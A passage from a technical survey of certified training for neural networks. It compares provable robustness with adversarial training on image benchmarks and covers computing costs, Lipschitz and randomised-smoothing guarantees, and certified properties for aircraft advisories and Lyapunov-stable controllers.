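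Melis and colleagues also trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist in the same setup, where AD-CERT led by up to 5.4 points of certified accuracy. But CC-Dist certified only 59.8% at ε = 2/255, nearly 5 points less than in its own paper. It used the settings chosen for AD-CERT and a different teacher, and Melis and colleagues accept that more tuning might narrow the gap. The CC-Dist paper had tried imitating the teacher's logits and found it about a point worse than imitating features at ε = 2/255. However, it applied the idea to CC-IBP's mixed logits, not to the attacked image alone, so it may not have tested the rival mechanism at its best either.

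Both leave the largest gap at the larger radius on CIFAR-10. There, AD-CERT's student has a clean accuracy of 53.7%, almost 20 points below its teacher's 73.6%. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, the student's accuracy is 36.7%, only 5.3 points below the teacher's 42.0%.

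## What a guarantee costs compared with adversarial training

To measure the downside of a guarantee, one has to train the same network with and without it and test both versions in the same way. Published results rarely allow this, because researchers often quote older figures obtained with other verifiers and less tuning. Mao and colleagues built the CTBENCH benchmark to fix this. They trained CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most of this field uses, with six certified methods and two adversarial ones, PGD training and EDAC. EDAC is a more recent variant intended to improve robustness on new images. They tuned each method's settings and ran one complete verifier, MN-BaB, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

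### The same network with and without a guarantee

Each cell in the table gives clean, adversarial and certified accuracy in per cent. The second column gives the clean accuracy of the same network after ordinary training.

| Data set | Ordinary | PGD | EDAC | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 / 98.97 / ≈0 | 99.58 / 98.95 / ≈0 | 98.87 / 98.27 / 98.26 | 99.18 / 98.44 / 98.37 |
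| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 / 93.83 / ≈0 | 99.51 / 95.02 / ≈0 | 98.54 / 94.30 / 93.80 | 98.74 / 94.55 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 / 72.41 / ≈0 | 89.18 / 72.42 / ≈0 | 67.49 / 56.10 / 55.99 | 78.82 / 67.69 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 / 35.93 / ≈0 | 78.95 / 42.48 / ≈0 | 48.51 / 35.48 / 35.28 | 54.28 / 36.02 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 / 33.16 / ≈0 | 46.79 / 33.16 / ≈0 | 26.77 / 19.84 / 19.82 | 35.97 / 28.49 / 27.73 |

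On MNIST, guaranteeing robustness lowers clean accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 9.9 points below that of PGD training and its adversarial accuracy is 4.7 points lower, but its network is proven robust on at least 64.4% of the test images. The gaps on TinyImageNet are similar, at 10.8 points for clean accuracy and 4.7 for adversarial accuracy.

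At 8/255, the guarantee lowers clean accuracy much more. PGD training already reduces this network's clean accuracy by 12.6 points compared with ordinary training, and MTL-IBP reduces it by another 24.4. With MTL-IBP, the network misclassifies almost half of all unaltered images.

Mao and colleagues note that certified training sometimes beats PGD training even under attack. At 8/255, SABR's adversarial accuracy is 36.11% and PGD's is 35.93%, but this difference is smaller than the sampling error on 10,000 images. PGD is also a weak baseline here. EDAC, a stronger adversarial training method, reached 42.48% with the same network, so adversarial training still leads by about 6 points.

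The attacks in the table also differ. Mao and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks, and PGD plus the verifier's search for counterexamples on the certified ones. They consider the two about equally strong, with the second slightly stronger on certified networks, so the difference probably has little effect on the comparison.

### What "about 0" means

Mao and colleagues measured the certified accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on only the first ten test images. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image and proved none of them robust. This doesn't show that the networks fail on those images. About seven in ten test images survive AutoAttack at ε = 2/255, so the verifier could probably neither prove nor disprove robustness for most of the ten.

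A sample of ten images also can't rule out a certified accuracy above zero. If the verifier could prove robustness for 26% of all images, a random sample of ten would include none of those images about 5% of the time. Checking the whole test set would be impractical, though, because the verifier would run for 84 days if it used its full time limit on each of the 7,241 images that survive the attack.

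The networks differ mostly in their number of unstable neurons, which a complete verifier has to split. Mao and colleagues estimated this number by feeding the network random inputs from the region and counting the neurons that switched. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP left at most 3.4% of neurons unstable, and IBP at most 1.3%.

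### How much of the progress is tuning

CTBENCH also found smaller differences between certified methods than earlier papers had reported. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, those papers gave a certified accuracy of 93.10% for IBP and 93.62% for the best recent methods. After tuning, IBP reached 93.80% and the best method, TAPS, reached 93.95%. Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, but this alone raised IBP only to 93.18%, so most of its gain came from tuning.

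Differences of a few tenths of a point are within the variation between runs. The 64.41% for MTL-IBP at 2/255 comes from a single run. Over three runs with different random seeds, MTL-IBP averaged 64.00%, with a standard deviation of 0.37, while STAPS averaged 63.96% and SABR 63.62%.

CTBENCH still reports only the version of each method with the highest certified accuracy. A developer might trade half a point of certified accuracy for three points of clean accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network found in the search is better on one measure and at least as good on the other.

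They searched for these fronts with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try. Each method got 300 training runs per benchmark. Complete verification of 300 networks would take too long, so they scored the networks during the search with fast incomplete verifiers. They then used αβ-CROWN, a complete verifier, to check only the networks on the front, or a sample of them where several were nearly identical.

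The table compares clean and certified accuracy in CTBENCH with a network that Kaulen and colleagues picked from each front for comparison.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 → 69.2 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 → 51.0 / 35.4 | 26.8 / 19.8 → 32.1 / 21.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 → 76.3 / 60.9 | 48.3 / 32.6 → 52.5 / 34.4 | 28.4 / 22.1 → 30.8 / 22.2 |
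| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 → 80.2 / 64.4 | 52.7 / 35.3 → 56.1 / 34.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 → 42.1 / 27.4 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 → 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.3 / 35.4 → 54.2 / 35.3 | 36.0 / 27.7 → 39.8 / 30.7 |

The older methods could be improved considerably. CROWN-IBP, from 2019, gained 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy at 2/255. Much of this gain came from restoring the gradual shift from the clean loss to the verified loss, which later work had dropped as unnecessary.

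At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP contribute to the combined front, with SABR better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contribute. Plain IBP reached 35.35% certified accuracy at this radius, so several years of new losses have barely raised certified accuracy there, although they have improved clean accuracy by a few points. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

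The fronts also lower the estimated loss in clean accuracy from a guarantee at small radii. Another SABR network had 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, which puts its clean accuracy 6.7 points below that of PGD training in CTBENCH. On TinyImageNet, SABR's clean accuracy of 42.1% is 4.7 points below that of PGD training. At 8/255 the gap is still more than 22 points. These comparisons are approximate because they combine results from two experiments and nobody searched as thoroughly for good PGD settings.

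Like most researchers in this field, Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images in their main experiments, which makes the scores somewhat too high. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. At 2/255, every front tuned on held-out images was worse than the one tuned on test images, and at 8/255 almost all of the front was worse. If the networks trained only on the remaining four-fifths, the smaller training set may explain part of the drop. Tuning on test images also raises the scores of the adversarially trained networks in CTBENCH, so the gaps between methods are probably more reliable than the scores.

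For the MTL-IBP networks on the front at 2/255, the scores from fast verifiers had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with those from the complete verifier. The search may therefore have missed better MTL-IBP networks, so the results may understate MTL-IBP's narrow lead in certified accuracy at 2/255.

### The cost in computing time

Certified training isn't necessarily slower than adversarial training. Mao and colleagues express the cost of processing one batch of images as a multiple of T, the time for an ordinary training step. With M attack steps in total, counting restarts, the costs are:

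- (M + 1)T for PGD training;
- 2T for IBP;
- 4T for CROWN-IBP, in a version that bounds the loss directly instead of one class at a time;
- (M + 2)T for SABR and MTL-IBP.

Most of the cost depends on M, the total number of attack steps, except in TAPS, which runs a separate attack for each class through the later layers. At 8/255, PGD training used ten attack steps with three restarts, so M was 30, while MTL-IBP worked best with a single step.

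The next table gives the measured times in hours. Mao and colleagues used a different graphics card for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and for TinyImageNet, so times can be compared within a row but not always between rows.

| Data set | Training: PGD | Training: EDAC | Training: IBP | Training: MTL-IBP | Verifying: IBP | Verifying: MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4.2 | 8.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
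| MNIST, 0.3 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 8.9 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.8 | 36 | 3.3 | 10 | 36 | 75 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 18 | 36 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 16 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28 | 56 | 19 | 42 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

IBP trained faster than PGD in every setting. At 8/255, training and verifying a network with IBP took less than half as long as PGD training alone. De Palma and colleagues found that adding a single-step attack to IBP increased training time by only about 15% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. On ImageNet64, their largest data set, training with MTL-IBP took about four days on one graphics card.

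Verification can take much longer than training. At 2/255, verifying the MTL-IBP network on 10,000 test images took 75 hours, an average of 27 seconds per image and more than seven times the training time. This time is hard to avoid, because on the same network interval bounds alone certified 0.6% of the images and CROWN-IBP 23.3%, compared with 64.4% for the complete verifier. For the network trained with IBP, the same three methods certified 54.2%, 54.6% and 56.0%. A developer who doesn't have time to run a complete verifier would therefore do better to train with plain IBP, even though MTL-IBP gives the better result with complete verification.

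Tuning multiplies the computing time. In the Pareto study, the 300 training runs for MTL-IBP took 237 hours on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, on much faster graphics cards than CTBENCH used, and 1,577 hours on TinyImageNet. Complete verification of the ten MTL-IBP networks on the CIFAR-10 Pareto front at 2/255 took another 1,311 hours.

Kaulen and colleagues found that a limit of 100 seconds per image, instead of 1,000, cut those 1,311 hours to 208 and left the front nearly the same. Their figures give a saving of 6.3 times, or 7.0 for SABR, although they describe it as more than ten. A short limit is enough to identify the best networks, but it lowers their certified accuracy, so a developer would still want the long limit for the final network. Kaulen and colleagues would prefer the field to aim for networks that take little compute to verify, partly because only groups with large computing budgets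 can do this work now.

### Adversarial training at a larger scale

CNN7 is small by current standards, and adversarial training does far better with larger networks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its top entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 93.68% clean and 73.71% adversarial accuracy. This network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first.

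This is 38 points above MTL-IBP's certified accuracy of 35.4%, but most of the gap has nothing to do with the guarantee. The network is a WideResNet with 94 layers, and its training used an additional 300 million synthetic images, while CTBENCH used the standard 50,000. EDAC's 42.5% is a better comparison because EDAC and MTL-IBP both used CNN7. That accounts for about 7 of the 38 points, and the other 31 come from a larger network, more data and a better training procedure.

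Those 31 points still matter to a developer, because adversarial training can use this scale and certified training so far mostly can't. Mao and colleagues note that the computation needed for complete verification grows exponentially with network size, and interval bounds get looser with depth. On ImageNet, the best adversarial accuracy that De Palma and colleagues cite is 57.7% at ε = 4/255. Certified accuracy on ImageNet64, a downscaled version, is still below 15% even at ε = 1/255.

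The second network on the leaderboard shows the risk of relying on attacks to measure robustness. MeanSparse adds an operation to the leading network that suppresses small variations in its internal values. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to the new operation cut its score to 73.10% and moved it to second. The drop is small compared with the collapse of some early defences, but nobody can rule out another one.

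A score of 100% may also be the wrong target at this radius. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the effect of network size, data and synthetic-image quality on adversarial accuracy, and predict that it will level off near 90%. In a small test, they estimated that human accuracy on the attacked images also levels off near 90%, because some attacks change an image so that its original label no longer fits. No network can both keep the original label on these images and classify them correctly.

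Some images seem to be hard for every certified method. For 5,206 of the 10,000 test images, CTBENCH could not prove any of six certified networks robust at 8/255. If the networks' failures had been independent, the expected number would have been 766. Invalid images can explain only a small part of this, since the large adversarially trained network withstands attacks on almost three-quarters of the test set.

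### Networks with a built-in limit on change

Some networks get their guarantee from their structure instead of from a verifier. The key quantity is the Lipschitz constant L: moving the input by a distance d moves the output by at most L·d. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of ten years of this work, gives the resulting certificate. If distance means the largest change to any pixel, as in the ε-balls so far, the class cannot change within a radius of

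margin / (2L).

The factor of 2 is there because the correct logit may fall while another rises. For the ℓ2 norm (ordinary straight-line distance), the factor is √2.

The certificate takes a single run of the network, but it is useful only if L is known and small. The simplest estimate of L multiplies the constants of the layers, and it is usually far too high. The toy network's output, m = 1.5 − |x|, is already a margin and never changes faster than x, so its true constant is 1. At x = 0, this proves the margin positive for every x closer than 1.5, which is the exact range. But the last layer adds two hidden values, so its constant is 2, and the product over the layers is also 2. With that estimate, the certified radius shrinks to 0.75, which doesn't cover the interval from −1 to 1.

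SortNet, from 2022, avoids this problem with neurons that sort their inputs and keep the constant at 1 for the largest-change distance. In the results that De Palma and colleagues collected, it certified 40.39% of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 54.84%. Its certified accuracy is about 5 points higher than that of any ReLU network trained with IBP-based losses, with the same kind of deterministic guarantee. It is also close to EDAC's adversarial accuracy on CNN7. The limit near 35% therefore seems specific to ReLU networks trained with interval bounds. But SortNet does worse at small radii, certifying 56.9% at 2/255 and 18.2% on TinyImageNet.

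Most other Lipschitz networks give deterministic guarantees for ℓ2 distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to networks with one to two billion parameters, compared with about 17 million in CNN7. It keeps the weight matrices orthogonal during training, so a layer can rotate its input but not stretch it. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 1, its certified accuracy was up to 8 points higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks. This is probably the best evidence so far that deterministic guarantees can benefit from scale.

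These radii aren't comparable with those in the tables above. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 allows a single brightness value to change from 0 to 1, but if all the values change, each can change only a little. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, so the largest cube that fits inside this ball has ε = 1/√3072, or about 4.6/255. Conversely, the largest ℓ2 ball that fits inside the cube for ε = 2/255 has a radius of only 2/255. Interval bounds don't work for the larger ℓ2 balls, because the smallest box around a ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

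### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing works with almost any network. It adds random noise to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. As *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it, the smoothed classifier picks the class y with the highest probability that f(x + δ) = y, where the noise δ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A small change to the image barely shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change these probabilities by much. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the guaranteed ℓ2 radius as

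r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the top class, p₂ an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

This is a weaker kind of guarantee than a verifier's. The program estimates the probabilities from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, which needs many runs of the network for every prediction. However, the method works with networks of any size.

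Noise makes images harder to classify, so recent systems first clean each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the errors this cleaning introduces, and reports the best ℓ2 results of this kind on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), smoothing can still certify only small attacks and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

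Smoothing clearly trails certified training on the ℓ∞ balls used in this field. Mao and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with an adaptive version of smoothing, whose best certified accuracy was 52.0% at 2/255 and 14.6% at 8/255, compared with 64.4% and 35.4% for MTL-IBP. Much of the gap is due to geometry, because smoothing certifies an ℓ2 ball, which needs a radius of 1.74 to contain the whole ℓ∞ cube at 8/255.

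### Does a certificate make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that, for security purposes, certified robustness does not yet provide the protection its name suggests, whereas the comparison so far has assumed that a proof over a small region is worth having.

Their main objection is that a certificate measures only the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, though researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Researchers have the true label of each test image, but that label isn't available in deployment. If an attacker has already altered a stop sign image so that the network classifies it as a speed limit sign, the altered image can get a certificate too.

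This is correct, but it matters less if the attacker is limited to changes of size ε. Suppose the system receives an altered image x′ and can certify it at radius ε. The original image x is then within ε of x′, so the network gives both the same class and the attack fails. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant in this case, but add that it may still be wrong. Certified accuracy accounts for such errors on average, because it counts only images that the network also classifies correctly. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether real attackers stay within ε.

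Attackers often have no reason to stay within the certified regions. They can rotate or shift an image, or change a few pixels by a lot, and the regions are small enough that changes invisible to people may exist just outside them. Attackers can also tamper with the training data or steal the model, which no certificate of this type addresses. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues tested their networks on images of digits with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Certified training improved accuracy on many of them compared with ordinary training, but both certified and adversarial training did worse than ordinary training when the brightness changed. A provably robust network may thus be less reliable at recognizing a stop sign in bright sunlight than an ordinarily trained one.

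Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help an attacker, because a published radius shows where searching is pointless. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. More broadly, they worry about "security theater", in which a company relies on the word "guarantee" and neglects its other defences.

They consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They agree, but think the language of guarantees will make users overestimate the protection. The second is that certification is still basic research for technical users, who can be expected to know its limits. They answer that even technical users need those limits spelled out, and that other people will rely on the systems later. The first reply seems stronger than they allow, because overconfidence is a reason to describe certificates more carefully, not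 to avoid them. They also give little evidence that certificates make users complacent, and rely largely on a comparison with privacy guarantees.

Most of these objections also apply to adversarial training. It usually defends the same ε-ball, and its accuracy under attack is even weaker evidence of robustness to rotations or sunlight. But the objections do affect whether the guarantee is worth the lost accuracy. At 8/255, CNN7 loses 24 points of clean accuracy on every kind of image it will be used on, while the proof helps only against an attacker who stays inside the ball.

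## Certified training for constraints other than image robustness

The certified networks discussed so far are all certified for one property, that small changes to an image don't alter its class. DL2 accepts a much wider range of constraints but proves none of them. Cordeiro and colleagues see the same divide across the field, with methods like IBP giving stronger guarantees than differentiable logics but usually expressing few properties. In principle, certified training can handle a wide range of constraints too, because a verifier can bound any formula built from comparisons once it is expressed as a single number. But many useful properties concern regions far larger than an ε-ball, where bounds are loose.

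### Bounding a formula

A comparison such as a ≤ b gets the score b − a, which is at least 0 when the comparison holds. Under Gödel's rules, "A and B" gets the minimum of the two scores and "A or B" gets the maximum. The margin is already a formula of this kind, since it is the minimum of several logit differences.

To prove a formula over a region, a verifier needs a lower bound of at least 0 on the formula's score. The smaller of the lower bounds for A and B is a valid lower bound for "A and B", and the larger is valid for "A or B". Training can raise these bounds by gradient descent, just as IBP training raises the bound on the margin. One could instead bound the sums and products in DL2's loss. The upper bound on that loss reaches zero in exactly the same cases, so the verifier can prove the same formulas, but the gradients differ.

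The rule for "or" can fail to prove a formula that is always true. For example, "x ≥ 0 or −x ≥ 0" is true for every number. But on the interval [−1, 1], the lowest value of x is −1, and so is the lowest value of −x, so the bound for the whole formula is −1 and the verifier proves nothing. A more precise method for bounding each part wouldn't help, because both bounds are already exact. The proof fails because different parts make the formula true at different inputs.

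Splitting the interval at 0 solves this. On [0, 1] the lower bound on x is 0, and on [−1, 0] the lower bound on −x is 0, so one part holds throughout each half.

Sometimes a verifier can avoid the split. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, build the maximum out of ReLUs:

max(a, b) = ½ · (a + b + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)).

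In the example, a + b = x − x = 0 and a ReLU is never negative, so even interval bounds give a minimum of 0. Terms in real specifications seldom cancel like this, so verifiers generally have to split the problem into cases.

The same split raises IBP's bound on the toy network's margin from −0.5 to the exact minimum, 0.5, without changing the weights, because only one of the network's two neurons can be active in each half.

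Halving the interval cuts it at 0 here only because the interval is symmetric around 0. On [−1, 1.2], repeated halving never cuts at exactly 0, and the piece containing 0 always fails the "or" formula, however small it gets. The toy network's property m ≥ 0 doesn't have this problem because it holds with a margin of 0.5. Splitting therefore works best on properties that hold with some margin.

### Splitting during training: aircraft advisories

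Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ART*, made splitting the input region part of training. They illustrate the method with a small network that receives an object's speed and direction relative to a car and scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". For objects ahead that are stationary or approaching, "report" must score higher. With the initial weights, interval analysis gives an upper bound of 11.875 on the lead of "ignore" over "report", while the largest lead that any input can cause is 6.375. Splitting the region into four parts and bounding each separately lowers the largest bound to 9.125.

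Each iteration of ART takes a gradient step to reduce the bounds and refines the pieces. In the example, 11 iterations and 76 pieces were enough to prove the property everywhere. For larger problems, Lin and colleagues used bounds more precise than intervals.

Their main test was ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that Katz and colleagues had used to test their verifier. The original system looks up its advice in a 2-gigabyte table, which 45 small networks approximate so that the system fits on board. Each network takes five measurements of the two aircraft's positions and speeds and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

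Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021) write out one of the ten standard properties in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*. If the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead and approaching almost head-on, and both aircraft are fast, then "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. At least one of the other four advisories must therefore score higher, which makes the property an "or" of four comparisons, whereas robustness to pixel changes never requires an "or" like this.

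ART made all 45 networks satisfy their safety properties, but it lowered their accuracy, which had been close to 100%. According to Leino and colleagues, accuracy fell to 94.4% for a group of 36 networks and 94.3% for the other nine, so roughly one advisory in 18 is now wrong. Lin and colleagues nevertheless describe the effect on accuracy as mild.

Leino and colleagues also warn that such training may not converge, and they propose a much simpler fix. They add a final layer that checks whether the current input meets a property's conditions and, if so, reorders the scores to satisfy the property. The layer keeps the network's first choice whenever some permitted order allows it. It adds less than a millisecond, regardless of the size of the network, and covers nine of the ten ACAS Xu properties. (The tenth limits the size of a score, not the order.)

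For properties like these, the extra layer is probably better than certified training. The layer works because any forbidden ranking of five scores is easy to repair. There is no similarly easy repair for a controller that fails to bring a drone back to level flight.

### What it takes to prove that a controller is stable

In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) trained controllers that provably return a system to a chosen resting state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. The controller is a network that maps the system's state x (for the pendulum, its angle and speed) to an action. Known equations of motion then give the next state, x′.

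The proof relies on a Lyapunov function V, which behaves like energy. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. Shi and colleagues choose a formula for V that guarantees this for any weights, and train V together with the controller. What remains to be proved is that, for every state x in a box B with V(x) below a threshold ρ,

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ) · V(x) and x′ is in B,

where κ is a small positive constant. Each step then removes at least a fixed fraction of the "energy", so after t steps V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its initial value, and the system approaches the resting state. The second part keeps the system inside the box, where the proof applies. The states in B with V(x) < ρ form the certified region of attraction. The verifier only has to consider a single step from each state, not whole trajectories.

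A one-dimensional example shows why linear bounds work better here than interval bounds. Suppose the controller halves the state at every step, so x′ = 0.5x, and let V(x) = |x| and κ = 0.1. The condition is then 0.5|x| ≤ 0.9|x|, which is true for every x. On a piece from a to b, with both positive, interval bounds compare the highest possible left side, 0.5b, with the lowest possible right side, 0.9a. The proof succeeds only if b is at most 1.8 times a, so pieces must be smaller nearer zero, and the piece that touches zero always fails. Linear bounds keep the dependence on x. After a split at 0, they reduce the condition on the positive side to −0.4x ≤ 0, which is true everywhere on that side.

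Shi and colleagues therefore use CROWN's linear bounds, and use IBP only for the ranges of the hidden neurons. In image training, linear bounds did better than IBP mainly on small regions, so they seem well suited to a method that repeatedly splits its regions. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, a 2026 paper on the same problem, also notes that interval methods often give useless bounds on large domains.

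### Training with branch and bound

The method, CT-BaB, turns the condition into a measure of violation:

g(x) = min( ρ − V(x), max(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x), 0) + distance of x′ outside B ).

The last term adds up how far each coordinate of x′ lies outside the box. The property holds at x exactly when g(x) ≤ 0. It requires that either x lies outside the certified region or both parts of the condition hold. Since g measures violation, it takes the minimum for the "or" and adds the violations of the two parts for the "and", as DL2 does.

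Training can satisfy the formula trivially, just as it can satisfy DL2's implications, by making V so large everywhere that almost no state meets the condition V(x) < ρ. Shi and colleagues therefore sample random states and add a penalty on high values of V when too few of them fall inside the region.

Training then goes as follows:

1. Cut B into a grid of smaller boxes, between about 12,000 and 58,000 depending on the system.
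2. Compute an upper bound on g over each box.
3. Run PGD inside each box to look for a state where g is high.
4. Adjust the controller and V to reduce the bounds that are above zero, together with the violations that PGD found and the penalty on small regions.
5. Cut every box whose bound is still positive in two, along whichever side lowers the loss most.
6. Repeat from step 2, and give the finished networks to the verifier α,β-CROWN.

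The PGD term, which has a weight of only 0.0001, is meant to remove real counterexamples quickly, so that the bounds are used mainly to make the rest provable. Because the boxes always cover B completely, a successful proof holds for every state in B, whereas a certified image classifier has guarantees only around images that someone has checked.

### How much the bounds help

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with controllers from Yang and colleagues (2024), who trained on counterexamples found with PGD, much as in adversarial training, and ran a verifier afterwards. The next table gives the verification time and the certified region's share of the box B, which is calculated from the published volumes. "Partial view" means that the controller must estimate the state from sensor readings, and the errors in that estimate count as extra inputs.

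| System | Inputs | Yang and colleagues: time | Yang and colleagues: share of B | CT-BaB: time | CT-BaB: share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 42% | 1.8 s | 88% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 33% | 2.2 s | 79% |
| Pendulum, partial view | 4 | 94 s | 27% | 5.3 s | 52% |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 2 | 39 s | 51% | 3.0 s | 58% |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 2 | 34 s | 29% | 3.6 s | 39% |
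| Cart with a pole | 4 | – | – | 2.7 s | 8.4% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | – | 16 s | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 h | 0.06% | 49 s | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor, partial view | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.0007% | 0.8 h | 0.11% |

CT-BaB was faster to verify and certified a larger region in every comparison. For the cart, the only baseline was a 2023 controller from Wu and colleagues, which took 2.2 minutes to verify and covered 0.2% of the box. The vertical take-off aircraft had no working baseline.

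The main result is a region 164 times larger for the quadrotor with a partial view. Since this compares volumes in eight dimensions, it corresponds to a region about 1.9 times as long in each direction, which is still a real improvement. The small percentages in the table are also shares of volume, so a region with 0.11% of an eight-dimensional box's volume could still extend over 43% of each side.

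Part of the speedup comes from reusing the boxes. CT-BaB exports its final boxes to the verifier, which would otherwise start from the whole of B. Verifying the quadrotor with a partial view took 0.8 hours with these boxes but hadn't finished after 12 hours without them. The verifier still had to split 6% of the exported boxes.

Training on bounds also takes longer. For the quadrotor with full information, CT-BaB trained for 1.5 hours and Yang and colleagues' method for 8 minutes, so CT-BaB's total time was slightly higher (1.5 hours against 1.2). With a partial view, CT-BaB's total was lower (2.8 hours against 9.0). The case for certified training is thus strongest where verification takes longest.

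### Disturbances and inexact models

Shi and colleagues assume that the equations of motion are exactly right, but a real pendulum has friction that nobody measured precisely, and wind pushes real drones around. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that makes this gap between model and reality explicit. Its controller and Lyapunov function come from CT-BaB, but a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion replaces the true equations. A proof on this benchmark therefore applies to the network's approximation of the motion.

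Junnarkar and colleagues build some of this uncertainty into the property they prove. In their first experiment, an outside force disturbs a pendulum by up to a tenth of its motor's maximum torque. They prove that under any such disturbance the pendulum stays inside the certified region, and that its total deviation from the resting state stays within a limit set by the disturbance and the starting state. In the second experiment, the motor's response may differ from the command by up to 25%, and they prove that the pendulum remains stable.

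The table lists the area of the certified region in the plane of angle and speed. The first row uses linear matrix inequalities, a standard tool in control theory that replaces each nonlinear function with a simple outer bound.

| Method | Disturbance | Uncertain motor |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities, original controller | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, original controller | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| α,β-CROWN, trained certificate only | 10.8 | 7.1 |
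| α,β-CROWN, trained certificate and controller | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The final region under disturbance is 78 times larger than the one from matrix inequalities. Switching to a better verifier alone made it 51 times larger, and training then enlarged it by another 52%.

Junnarkar and colleagues trained only on counterexamples from PGD and random samples, without any bounds in the loss. PGD found no violation in an area of 13.1, and α,β-CROWN certified 12.5 of it, whereas verifiers prove almost nothing for adversarially trained image classifiers. This is probably because the problem has only five inputs, so the verifier can keep splitting the input region until its bounds are tight. Certified training looks optional for a system this small, although it might have shortened the verification, which took 26 minutes in the first experiment and 96 in the second.

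### Which specifications the verifier accepts

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to express many other control properties in a form that one verifier can handle. The verifier accepts any combination of "and", "or" and "if … then" over inequalities, as long as the inputs lie in a box. The functions in these inequalities can include networks, arithmetic, sines and cosines, and derivatives.

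The box is a nuisance, because a Lyapunov condition applies only where V(x) < ρ, and that set is rarely a box. Li and colleagues deal with this by checking an implication over a surrounding box. The formula becomes "V(x) ≥ ρ, or V falls and x′ stays in B", which they rewrite as an "and" of two "or"s:

(V(x) ≥ ρ or V falls) and (V(x) ≥ ρ or x′ stays in B).

The verifier proves each "or" separately. If any one part of the "or" has a high enough lower bound on a piece of the box, the verifier discards that piece. Otherwise, it splits the piece.

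They give similar recipes for several other guarantees:

- **Stability in continuous time**, where V must fall along the direction of motion.
- **Barrier functions**, which show that a system never leaves a safe set. A function h is positive inside the set and zero at its edge, and the property limits how fast h may fall as it approaches zero.
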